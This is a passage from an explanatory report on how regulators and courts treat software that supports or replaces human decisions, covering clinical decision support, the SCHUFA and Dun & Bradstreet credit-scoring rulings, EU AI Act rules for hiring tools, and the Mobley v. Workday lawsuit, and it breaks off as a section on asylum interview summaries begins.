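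Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Some physicians may not have known how to question the model, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions later work suggesting that doctors benefit more with training. Still, physicians who could reliably tell good advice from bad should have gained more than two points.

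### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that software should stop making recommendations and then justifying them. Under his alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, the doctor considers several possible diagnoses, the software gives her the evidence for and against each, and she decides which is right.

One way to measure the evidence is to compare how often a finding occurs in people with and without the disease:

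weight of evidence = log [P(finding | disease) / P(finding | no disease)].

A finding's weight is positive if it supports the diagnosis and negative if it counts against it. Suppose that high lactate, a possible sign that tissues lack oxygen, occurs in 60% of feverish patients with sepsis and 20% of those without it, and that normal blood pressure occurs in 40% and 80% respectively. High lactate then triples the odds of sepsis, and normal blood pressure halves them. If one in ten feverish patients has sepsis and the two findings are independent within each group, the odds for a patient with both findings rise from 1 to 9 to 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14%. A doctor who sees both findings might remember that the patient has just had a seizure, which can also raise lactate. If she saw only "14%", she would not know that lactate had affected the number.

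Le, Miller and colleagues tested software of this kind in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). People who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions, and relied on the AI less, than people who saw a recommendation. They were also slightly more likely to disregard the AI when it could have helped them. In earlier experiments, reported in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Gajos and Mamykina asked people to make nutrition decisions. Participants who saw a recommendation with an explanation decided better than those without help, but learned nothing from it. Those who saw only the explanation and had to reach their own conclusion also decided better, and they did learn.

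Neither set of experiments involved doctors treating patients, so the results support testing the idea in hospitals but not yet adopting it. The software still selects the evidence a doctor sees, and a biased selection could mislead the doctor much as a biased list of diagnoses does.

Miller's approach may also suit sepsis less well than other diseases. It helps a doctor choose among diagnoses she has already thought of, whereas a sepsis alarm is meant to alert a doctor who has not thought of sepsis. The software could suggest sepsis as a possibility, but that would bring back some of the influence of a recommendation. And if the doctor had to decide within minutes, the FDA would probably still regard the software as a device.

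### The argument over looser rules

Developers' main legal complaint is that the FDA added conditions Congress did not write. Brad Thompson, a lawyer who advises them, argued in 2022 that the time-critical test went beyond the Act and hampered both developers and the physicians who use their products, as reported in BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*. Bill Cassidy, a US senator and physician, also objected in 2024 that the guidance departed from the Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. They have a point, because none of the four criteria mentions time. But the fourth requires that a doctor be able to review the reasons, which she cannot do without time to read them.

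There is also a medical case for looser rules. Doctors make mistakes when they are rushed, so good software may help most in urgent cases. Adding unsuitable options to a list just to avoid regulation could also make the right treatment harder to find. Marty Makary, the surgeon who led the FDA when it issued the 2026 guidance, presented the changes as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation.

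Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they worry that risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients if developers have not properly validated them. This worry is well founded, because a doctor cannot validate a score by reviewing one patient. She can check that the software is using the right blood pressure reading, but she would need data on many patients, as in the Michigan study, to find out whether the score predicts anything. The FDA recommends that developers of exempt software describe their validation studies, but it does not examine those studies before the software goes on sale.

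The exemption also affects who is blamed. If exempt software misleads a doctor, its maker can point out that she was free to review the reasons and reject the advice. That is a fair reply if she had the time and information to find the mistake. It is much weaker if no individual doctor could have detected that the score was unreliable, because the maker was in a far better position to know.

For generative AI, the FDA is considering rules that depend more on the degree of risk. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that sorts software functions by what they do and how serious the consequences of an error would be. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the four kinds of activity: giving information without directing action, directing action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The agency may also treat information as riskier if users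 cannot verify it, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. Developers could then have to provide more evidence where doctors are less able to check the output.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's discussion paper does not settle which generative AI programs count as devices. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent the agency hundreds of comments on the paper. Until the FDA issues formal guidance, a developer whose chatbot suggests diagnoses to doctors has to work out how the four criteria from 2016 apply to the chatbot.

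## Credit scores: when a number supplied to a bank counts as the decision

The American exemption for clinical software depends on whether a doctor could check the reasons for a recommendation, even if she never does. For credit scores, the EU's highest court instead considers what the recipient actually does with the score.

A credit score estimates how likely someone is to repay. SCHUFA, a private German company, assigns each person to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes she will behave as they did. It supplies the resulting scores to banks and other businesses.

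A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

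The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether producing the score was itself a decision. The Court of Justice ruled that it was in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment.

### From a probability to a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect her to a similar degree. The court reads this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and protects her interests, or she explicitly consents.

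SCHUFA's scoring fell under the prohibition only if it met three conditions.

The rule applied only if there was a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says a decision may include a "measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The court concluded that the term is broad enough to cover a calculated probability of repayment.

The decision had to be solely automated. This requirement was easily met because everyone accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which the GDPR defines as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.

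Finally, the effect had to be significant. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The EU court held that the score therefore affected her significantly, at the very least.

The second condition concerns what SCHUFA does. A bank employee who signs every refusal plays no part in calculating the score, so her signature does not stop it from being solely automated. The third condition concerns what the bank does, and she affects whether it is met only if she goes against the score often enough that it no longer determines the result.

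In the four stages of automation, SCHUFA's score belongs to analysis and the bank chooses the action, so SCHUFA could fairly say that a probability does not tell anyone what to do. But if the bank has already decided to refuse everyone below a certain score, it has nothing left to choose once the score arrives. According to the National Law Review, the court rejected SCHUFA's view that any harm comes from the independent decision of whoever uses the score.

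The court also considered what would happen if it treated the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision. People subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA would not have to provide this, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might have to, but generally could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates scores. An applicant might then be unable to get an explanation from either company.

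This is a good argument for making the agency explain its scores, but it does not prove that the score has to count as the decision. The law could put the whole duty on banks, which could then refuse to buy scores that came without an explanation. But a bank could try to escape the duty by having an employee make the final decision, and the applicant would still not know how SCHUFA had scored her.

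### Two lenders with the same score

Suppose two lenders buy credit scores from the same agency, and each has 200 applicants who score below 50. The first lender refuses 196 based on the score alone. At the second, loan officers consider the score alongside each applicant's payslips, bank statements and explanation of any missed payments, and they refuse 120.

The score is a decision for the first lender's applicants but probably only information for the second lender's, even when the same person applies to both with the same score.

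A high refusal rate is good evidence that a lender relies on the score, but it can mislead. Suppose the second lender refused 170 of its 200 low scorers. People with low scores often have weak finances, so the officers might have refused most of them anyway. The lender could find out by having other officers assess the same files with the score hidden. If they refused 165, the score may have changed as few as five decisions, whereas if they refused 100, it changed at least 70.

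The court did not say how much reliance is enough. Its answer repeats the phrase "draws strongly" from the Wiesbaden court's question, while its reasoning also refers to a "determining role". Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, describe lenders who "rely heavily" on scores. A lender that refuses 98% of low scorers without looking at their applications is clearly covered under any of these wordings. It is much less clear whether a lender is covered when an outside score contributes half the points in its own formula.

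### What the agency can know about its clients

The test creates a problem for the agency, which may have thousands of clients and cannot watch their loan officers at work. If a lender stops reading files, the agency's score can become an automated decision even though the agency has changed nothing.

A credit-scoring agency can require clients to report how they use scores and what share of low scorers they refuse. If it also collects records of new loans, it can compare them with the scores it sent out. Some clients will still misreport what they do, but an agency that never asks has a weak claim to ignorance, especially since many lenders buy scores to spend less time assessing applicants.

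The agency could also assume that every client relies strongly on the score and offer all applicants an explanation. This may not take much extra work, since the agency needs to work out how to explain its method only once. But explanations alone do not make the scoring lawful, because the agency also needs one of the three exceptions to apply. A contract telling lenders not to rely on the score alone would not help much if they did so anyway, because the test depends on how they actually use the score.

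An agency that asked a lender the right questions and received false answers is not to blame for the lender's habits. It can still reasonably owe the applicant an explanation, because only the agency can give one. It is to blame for careless errors in its data, whoever uses the score. The lender is responsible for its threshold and for refusing people without looking beyond the score.

The Wiesbaden court thought that only one provision of German law could authorise SCHUFA's scoring as an exception to the prohibition. It had serious doubts about that provision, which regulates the use of scores but not their production. If the provision is invalid, SCHUFA has been breaking the prohibition. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to Wiesbaden to settle this point.

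### What an explanation has to contain

In the next case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. It told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

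The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) holds that a person in her position has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how it reached the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

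Suppose a score starts at 40, adds 2 points for each year at the same address and 3 for each year in the same job, and subtracts 15 for each unpaid bill. A woman with two years at her address, three years in her job and one unpaid bill scores

40 + (2 × 2) + (3 × 3) − 15 = 38.

If the lender requires a score of 50, the agency could tell her that she would have scored 53 without the unpaid bill. This is more useful to her than the formula, because she may have a receipt showing that she paid the bill. The agency could also tell her, just as truthfully, that she would have passed with six more years at her address. That would give her nothing to challenge, so a company can make an explanation much less useful by choosing which changes to mention.

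The applicant can catch some mistakes more easily than a doctor reviewing a program's advice, because she knows her own history and has a strong reason to look for errors. But she sees the explanation only after the bank has refused her. She also cannot tell from her own case whether the formula predicts repayment, just as a doctor cannot validate a sepsis score from one patient.

The applicant also cannot easily tell whether the explanation is true, which was CK's problem. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The EU court did not require that much. If a company says the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator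 or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. National law cannot set a general rule exempting trade secrets from disclosure.

This right to an explanation applies to decisions covered by Article 22. An applicant turned down by the lender whose officers read the whole file may therefore have no right to an explanation of her score, although she can still ask for her data. Applicants to the first lender have stronger rights after a decision, even though that lender gives their applications less attention.

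### Meaningful human involvement

Lenders can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee review the score before refusing credit. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, this review must be more than a token gesture. The employee must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision, which is close to requiring independent review.

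A bank can easily meet such a standard on paper. An officer who handles 300 applications in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, barely enough to read a bank statement. The share of scores that officers overrule is also an unreliable guide, since a low share could mean that they never look or that the scores are usually right. A better check is to insert deliberately wrong scores into realistic files and count how many the officers catch.

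Britain wrote the idea into law in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act drops the general prohibition on such decisions when they do not use sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender can therefore refuse loans automatically if it tells applicants about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention.

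The dispute over SCHUFA matters less in Britain, because treating a score as a decision would usually trigger these safeguards rather than a ban. The Act does not specify whether a score that an agency passes to a lender is itself a decision. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment, but it does not bind them, because the EU's court issued it after Britain had left the EU.

### The proposal to change Article 22

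The European Commission wants to loosen the EU rule as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's chamber of labour in Brussels, says the Commission wants to abandon the current general ban and make automated decisions easier. The campaign group EDRi (2026) also objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

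Much of the argument is about the word "necessary" in the exception for contracts. A strict reading would almost never allow an automated loan decision, because a person could always do the job more slowly. But a loose reading could let companies create the necessity themselves. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, warns that automation could become lawful simply because the business model depends on it. For example, a lender that employs no loan officers could say it has no other way to decide.

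National governments have resisted part of the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the structure of Article 22. The next version, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), also kept the prohibition with limited exceptions, but added that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could be made another way. That gives lenders much of the practical benefit of the Commission's proposal, although applicants would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

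This was still a working draft in April 2026. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks with the European Parliament will start once it has agreed its own position, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

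Another EU law, the Platform Work Directive, avoids much of the problem. It protects people who find work through apps, such as delivery couriers, and its rules on human review cover decisions "taken or supported" by automated systems (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026, *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*). A courier therefore does not have to prove how strongly a manager relied on a score. A similar rule for credit would give the careful lender's applicants the same rights as everyone else, but it would also require a review from lenders whose officers had already read the whole file.

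## Hiring software: extracting, ranking and rejecting applications

Under EU data protection law, a credit score counts as a decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The EU's AI Act classifies hiring software by its maker's intended use, before any employer has used it. In the United States, a lawsuit against the software company Workday may settle whether the maker of such software has to pay when employers using it reject people unlawfully.

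Suppose a hotel chain gets 1,000 applications for 20 receptionist jobs. It could use software that only copies the dates of each applicant's past jobs into a table. It could also use software that polishes a recruiter's rejection letter, points out when she departs from past practice, ranks the applicants, or rejects some of them without her.

### What the AI Act exempts

The AI Act lists recruiting and selecting people as a "high-risk" use of AI, including targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Under the Act's extra rules for high-risk systems, the systems must perform accurately and allow human oversight, and their makers must assess and reduce the risks.

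Article 6(3) exempts a system on this list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The maker has to show that it intends the system for at least one of four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
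- preparing for an assessment.

A system can never be exempt if it profiles people, for instance by evaluating their reliability or performance at work.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the maker of a system that does one of the four tasks does not have to prove separately that it is harmless or has "no material influence" on decisions. But the Commission interprets the four tasks narrowly, so software that affects the substance of a decision does not qualify. Makers assess their own systems, record their reasons and register exempt systems in an EU database. Authorities can check these assessments and fine a maker that misclassified its software to avoid the rules.

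The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under the draft, the hotel chain's software would probably be classified as follows.

| What the software does | Exempt task it might fit | Likely status |
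|---|---|---|
| Copies dates into a table | Narrow procedural task, or preparation | Exempt |
| Polishes a finished letter | Improving finished human work | Exempt |
| Flags departures from past practice | Detecting patterns | Exempt if it profiles nobody |
| Ranks applicants | None | High-risk |
| Rejects applicants | None | High-risk |

### From a table of dates to a rejection

Copying dates into a table closely matches the example of turning unstructured data into structured data in the Act's preamble. The recruiter still has to compare the applicants. If the software misreads "2019–2023" as "2019–2020", she may wrongly conclude that someone has too little experience, but she can find the mistake by opening the application. The exemption does not depend on how often the software makes such mistakes, and the Commission accepts that some risk may remain.

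A small addition to the table could end the exemption. If a new column shows whether each applicant has the three years' experience the job requires, the software is comparing applicants with the selection criteria, even though the calculation is trivial. A recruiter with 1,000 applications may then open only those marked "yes". The Commission treats such a comparison as high-risk if it can restrict someone's access to a job.

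The preamble also mentions improving a text that someone has already written. If the recruiter has decided to reject an applicant and written the letter, software can correct the spelling and soften the tone. It must not change the applicant's position, for instance by turning "we will keep your application for next season" into "we will not consider you again". The order of the work also matters, because if the software drafts the letter, including the reasons for the rejection, and the recruiter edits it, she is improving the software's work.

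The Commission makes a similar distinction for job descriptions. Software that writes a description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications is exempt, but software that chooses the qualifications itself is high-risk because they affect who can get the job.

Software that flags departures from past practice is harder to classify. Suppose a recruiter has finished assessing an application and rejected it. The software then shows her that her colleagues invited nine out of ten earlier applicants with similar experience, and lists those cases. She rereads the whole file and decides whether the difference was justified. The Commission would allow this if the software explains the discrepancy and does not propose a new outcome.

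The software would lose the exemption if it profiled anyone, including the recruiter. In one of the Commission's examples, a system checks hiring decisions for inconsistencies and also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews. Software may therefore keep the exemption if it flags one unusual decision, but probably not if it reports that a particular recruiter is harsher than her colleagues.

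To call a rejection unusual, the software has to estimate what earlier recruiters would have decided, which comes close to evaluating the applicant, and the draft leaves this difficulty unresolved. The estimate also carries over any prejudice those recruiters had. If they routinely turned down people with career gaps, the software would flag a recruiter for inviting one of them to interview.

Ranking does not qualify for the exemption. The Commission does not regard scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task, or a specific evaluation of a case as merely preparatory. Predicting how well people would do a job is also profiling, which rules out the exemption by itself.

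A ranking can have much the same effect as a rejection. At three minutes each, the recruiter would need 50 hours to read all 1,000 applications but only five to read the top 100. Suppose she would want to interview 60 of the applicants if she read every application, and the software puts 45 of those 60 in the top 100. If she reads only the top 100, the other 15 lose their chance of an interview, although neither she nor the software has formally rejected them.

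Software that ranks applications is already high-risk under the AI Act, so having it also send the rejections does not change its classification. Automating the rejections matters more under the GDPR, whose preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of a solely automated decision.

The AI Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so it may not cover some automatic rejections. For example, an online form might reject everyone who answers "no" to "Can you work nights?" without a recruiter reading the application. The form is probably not an AI system, because it follows a rule that a person wrote. The Act can, however, cover a system that ranks applicants, even if recruiters are free to ignore the ranking.

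Software can also affect who gets a job before anyone applies, by deciding who sees the advertisement. People who never see it have no rejection to challenge, and will probably never know that the job existed. The Commission would always treat this software as high-risk if it profiles people to make that decision. Placing an advertisement for nurses on a nursing website would fall outside the rule, because anyone who visits the site can see it.

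### Why a human reviewer does not change the classification

According to the Commission, software that ranks job applicants does not escape the high-risk rules because a recruiter must approve every ranking. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is to rank applicants whether or not someone reviews the result. The Act also requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so providing it cannot exempt a system from the rules. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system is a ranking tool that users are free to override.

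People's work can still be evidence of which task the software performs. Software that polishes a letter is exempt only because a person has already written the letter. But the person's work has to define the software's task, and a recruiter's later approval of a ranking does not make the ranking a preparatory task.

This is nearly the opposite of the American approach to clinical software, which exempts software partly because a doctor can check the reasons for its recommendations. The Commission's approach has a practical advantage, because a maker has to classify its product before selling it, when it cannot know whether recruiters will read every application or only the top ten. The experiments with pilots and radiologists also give little reason to assume that a reviewer will catch most errors.

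The disadvantage is that an employer's careful use of the software doesn't change its classification. The software is high-risk both for a hotel that reads every application before looking at the ranking and for one that reads none. That seems acceptable, because many of the duties concern whether the software works properly, which neither hotel could easily find out from its own hiring.

Makers of general chatbots also cannot rely on just a line in their terms of service to exclude hiring. If a company presents its chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude hiring, the European Commission would count hiring among the chatbot's intended purposes. If the company has clearly excluded hiring and the hotel chain uses the chatbot to rank applicants anyway, the chain may become responsible for the maker's duties.

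### Components and agents

A maker could also split the ranking among programs that each look harmless, with one extracting dates, another matching job titles to a standard list, and a third putting the applications in order. The Commission would assess them as a single system if their combined output materially influences decisions about applicants. The same date-extracting program is therefore exempt if its table goes to a recruiter, but part of a high-risk system if the table goes to a ranking program.

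The Commission takes the same view of AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Suppose the hotel chain tells an agent to fill 40 interview slots. The agent opens the inbox, extracts work histories, searches them for phrases from the job advertisement, checks the recruiters' calendars and emails 40 people. Most of these actions are clerical, but together they determine who gets an interview, which someone classifying each action separately could miss.

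A component stays exempt only if it is separable and does not feed anything that materially influences how someone decides a case. A program that corrects the spelling in the agent's emails would probably qualify. The company that makes the date extractor has more trouble telling whether its product qualifies, because it may not know that a customer has connected it to a ranking program. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how the companies involved should divide these duties.

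McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's commentary on the draft, concludes that the exemption offers employers only limited relief. That seems right, since an employer with 1,000 applications mostly wants help evaluating them, which the exemption doesn't cover.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act also exempts systems already on the market before a cut-off date, unless their makers change the design significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless. For now, applicants in Europe depend mainly on data protection and discrimination law.

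### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday's platform, and every one rejected him. He says one of the jobs had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing for the same company. He sent another application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, claiming that its screening software discriminated by race, age and disability.

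Workday asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies and that it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims go ahead in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). At that stage she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so she did not find that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

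The surviving claims are for disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. Mobley has to identify the practice and show that it causes a significant disadvantage. Lin dismissed his claim that Workday discriminated on purpose. She also dismissed his claim that Workday was an employment agency, because he had found the jobs himself.

His main argument is that Workday is the employers' agent. The federal laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin reasoned that a company can be liable as an agent when an employer delegates a traditional employer task to it, such as deciding whom to reject, whether the company uses people or software to do it. An earlier court had held a benefits administrator liable for using life-expectancy tables that led to higher pensions for men. Under Workday's argument, Lin wrote, the administrator could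 have escaped liability by selling the employer a program to do the same calculation.

Lin also asked Workday's lawyers about an imaginary vendor whose software secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers who use it do not know this, so they cannot be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor is not their agent, apparently nobody is liable for the intentional discrimination.

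She made clear that many software companies are not agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in determining whom to hire. Nor is the company whose email program sends the rejections. Workday's software, by contrast, allegedly rejects some applicants and recommends others.

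The difference between the spreadsheet and Workday's software is who made the judgment. The employer decided to exclude older people, and the spreadsheet only carried that out. Workday's software allegedly itself assessed who was suitable. The difference doesn't depend on how much effect the software has, since the spreadsheet removes every applicant over 40, whereas a recruiter can ignore a recommendation.

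The cause of the 1:50 a.m. rejection therefore matters. The law firm Seyfarth points out that the software may only have applied an employer's own minimum requirement. If so, it worked much more like the spreadsheet, and the speed of the rejection is little evidence that Workday's software evaluated Mobley.

### What a hundred rejections can show

Lin thought that the number of rejections, together with the other allegations, made it plausible that the software was at fault. How surprising the number is depends on the odds. If a qualified applicant has a 5% chance of passing the first screening each time, and the results are independent, the chance of failing 100 times in a row is

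0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.6%.

An applicant with a 2% chance of success on each application has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of being rejected 100 times in a row, so such a run would not be remarkable. A long run of rejections also does not show whether the cause was age, race, disability or something else about the application.

Shared software makes such runs of rejections more likely. Suppose ten employers each have a recruiter with a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular good applicant, independently of the others. The chance that all ten reject him is 0.3¹⁰, or about one in 170,000. If all ten instead use one program that has a 30% chance of misjudging him and gives the same answer every time, there is a 30% chance that all ten will reject him. Workday says each customer configures the software differently, which would put the real figure between these two.

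### How the case has grown

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim together with other applicants aged 40 and over, and more than 15,000 people have joined. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports her view that the central issue is whether the system disadvantages older applicants, and that common evidence can address this regardless of how much weight each employer gives the recommendations. In the SCHUFA judgment, by contrast, the lender's reliance on the score was central. But reliance could still matter when someone has to prove harm, because a company that ignores rankings cannot have rejected an applicant for a low one.

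Workday then argued that the federal age law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue for disparate impact. According to HR Dive, it noted that two federal appeals courts had read the law the same way. Lin disagreed, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. A higher court could still reverse her on this point, which would end the age claim.

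In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California's discrimination law, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the software from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday's liability as an agent under that law depends on its own conduct, not on whether its customers are liable. Lin threw out two additions that the plaintiffs did not have permission to make: a claim of bias against Asian Americans, and a theory that Workday was liable for using the software to hire its own staff.

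The plaintiffs have since asked to represent much larger groups of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that Workday applied the same screening logic across its customers, so a court can decide once whether that logic discriminates. Workday opposed the request on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the group of 15,000. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

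### Workday's reply that its customers decide

Workday denies the claims. In a statement quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, it says that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep full control. It also says that the software looks only at qualifications, not race, age or disability. This second point does not answer a claim of disparate impact, because qualifications can be closely linked to age or health. For example, software that marks applicants down for career gaps will tend to disadvantage those who have been seriously ill.

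Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three features in dispute. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Two companies built the features, and customers choose whether to switch them on. Workday argues that a court would therefore have to look at each job separately to tell whether an employer had delegated anything.

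The argument that customers made every decision is stronger for those whose recruiters read every application than for those whose recruiters read only the best matches. Mobley's complaint also quotes a statement on Workday's website that its software can save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". If customers used it that way, it is hard to accept that they made every decision.

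In Europe, the argument would probably not affect how regulators classify the features. The Commission's draft treats software as high-risk if it assesses how well applicants match a job or searches a CV database to produce a shortlist, even if the recruiter is free to choose.

Workday's objections to the evidence are more serious. It says there is no evidence that its features assessed the great majority of the 15,000 people who joined the age claim. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages. It points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not.

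The comparison between employers is weaker evidence than it seems, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, whether or not the software is biased. It would be more useful to compare the interview rates of younger and older applicants where the features are off and where they are on. Suppose 10% of younger applicants and 9% of older ones get an interview where the features are off, and 10% and 6% do where they are on. If the employers and jobs are otherwise similar, the wider gap would suggest that the features disadvantage older people. Where the data lack ages, researchers could estimate them from graduation years, which many résumés include.

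Workday can make this comparison more easily than its customers can. A hotel chain that hires 20 receptionists has too few results to detect a gap of a few percentage points, while more than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, though not all of them for hiring. So if the software disadvantages older applicants, Workday has a large share of the moral responsibility for not finding out. The hotel chain is responsible for switching the features on and for deciding that its recruiters would read only the top 100 applications.

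Holding Workday liable would not excuse the employers, since they cannot avoid liability for discrimination by delegating their hiring. Connecticut has explicitly barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### "Assist" or "replace"

New York City requires a yearly bias audit of hiring software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" their own judgment. Under the city's rules, this includes relying on a score or ranking alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions. California's privacy rules apply to technology that businesses use to "replace or substantially replace" human decisions. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it with other relevant information and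 has the authority to change the result. California's civil rights rules are broader and also cover software that helps a person decide. In September 2026, California banned employers from firing people by AI alone. Employers can more easily avoid a ban worded like that, because a manager's approval may be enough, depending on how much review the law requires.

Suppose the hotel chain gives the software's ranking 40% of the weight in its final choice, an interview 35% and a language test 25%. A recruiter studies all three and can change the result. New York's law applies to software that assists a decision, and it covers this ranking because the ranking counts for more than any other factor. California's privacy rules don't cover it, because the recruiter still makes the decision. If the chain cut the ranking's weight to 30% and raised the interview's to 45%, New York's law would no longer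 cover the ranking.

However, these weights matter only for applicants who get an interview. If the chain interviews only the 100 applicants the software ranks highest, and nobody reads the other 900 applications, the chain has rejected 900 people based on the ranking alone. Both sets of rules would then probably apply to that step, however carefully the recruiter chose among the people she interviewed.

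New York's law has had less effect than its wording suggests. Employers can face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but Mills mentions a December 2025 state audit that criticised the city's enforcement. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if they never learn that software ranked them.

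## Asylum interviews: a summary that replaces reading the file

An official who reads a software summary of an asylum interview may not realise she has skipped anything, unlike a recruiter who knows she has read only the 100 applications that software ranked highest out of 1,000.

People who seek asylum in Britain explain in an interview why they are afraid to go home. An official at the Home Office, the interior ministry, then decides whether they qualify as refugees. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that three barristers wrote for the digital rights campaign, sets out the legal requirements. The official must decide whether the applicant probably has a characteristic, such as a religion or a political opinion, that would make him fear persecution, whether he does fear it, and whether there is a reasonable likelihood that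 he would face it if he returned. The courts expect officials to consider everything that could bear on the claim, even details that deserve little weight.

### Two systems at the Home Office

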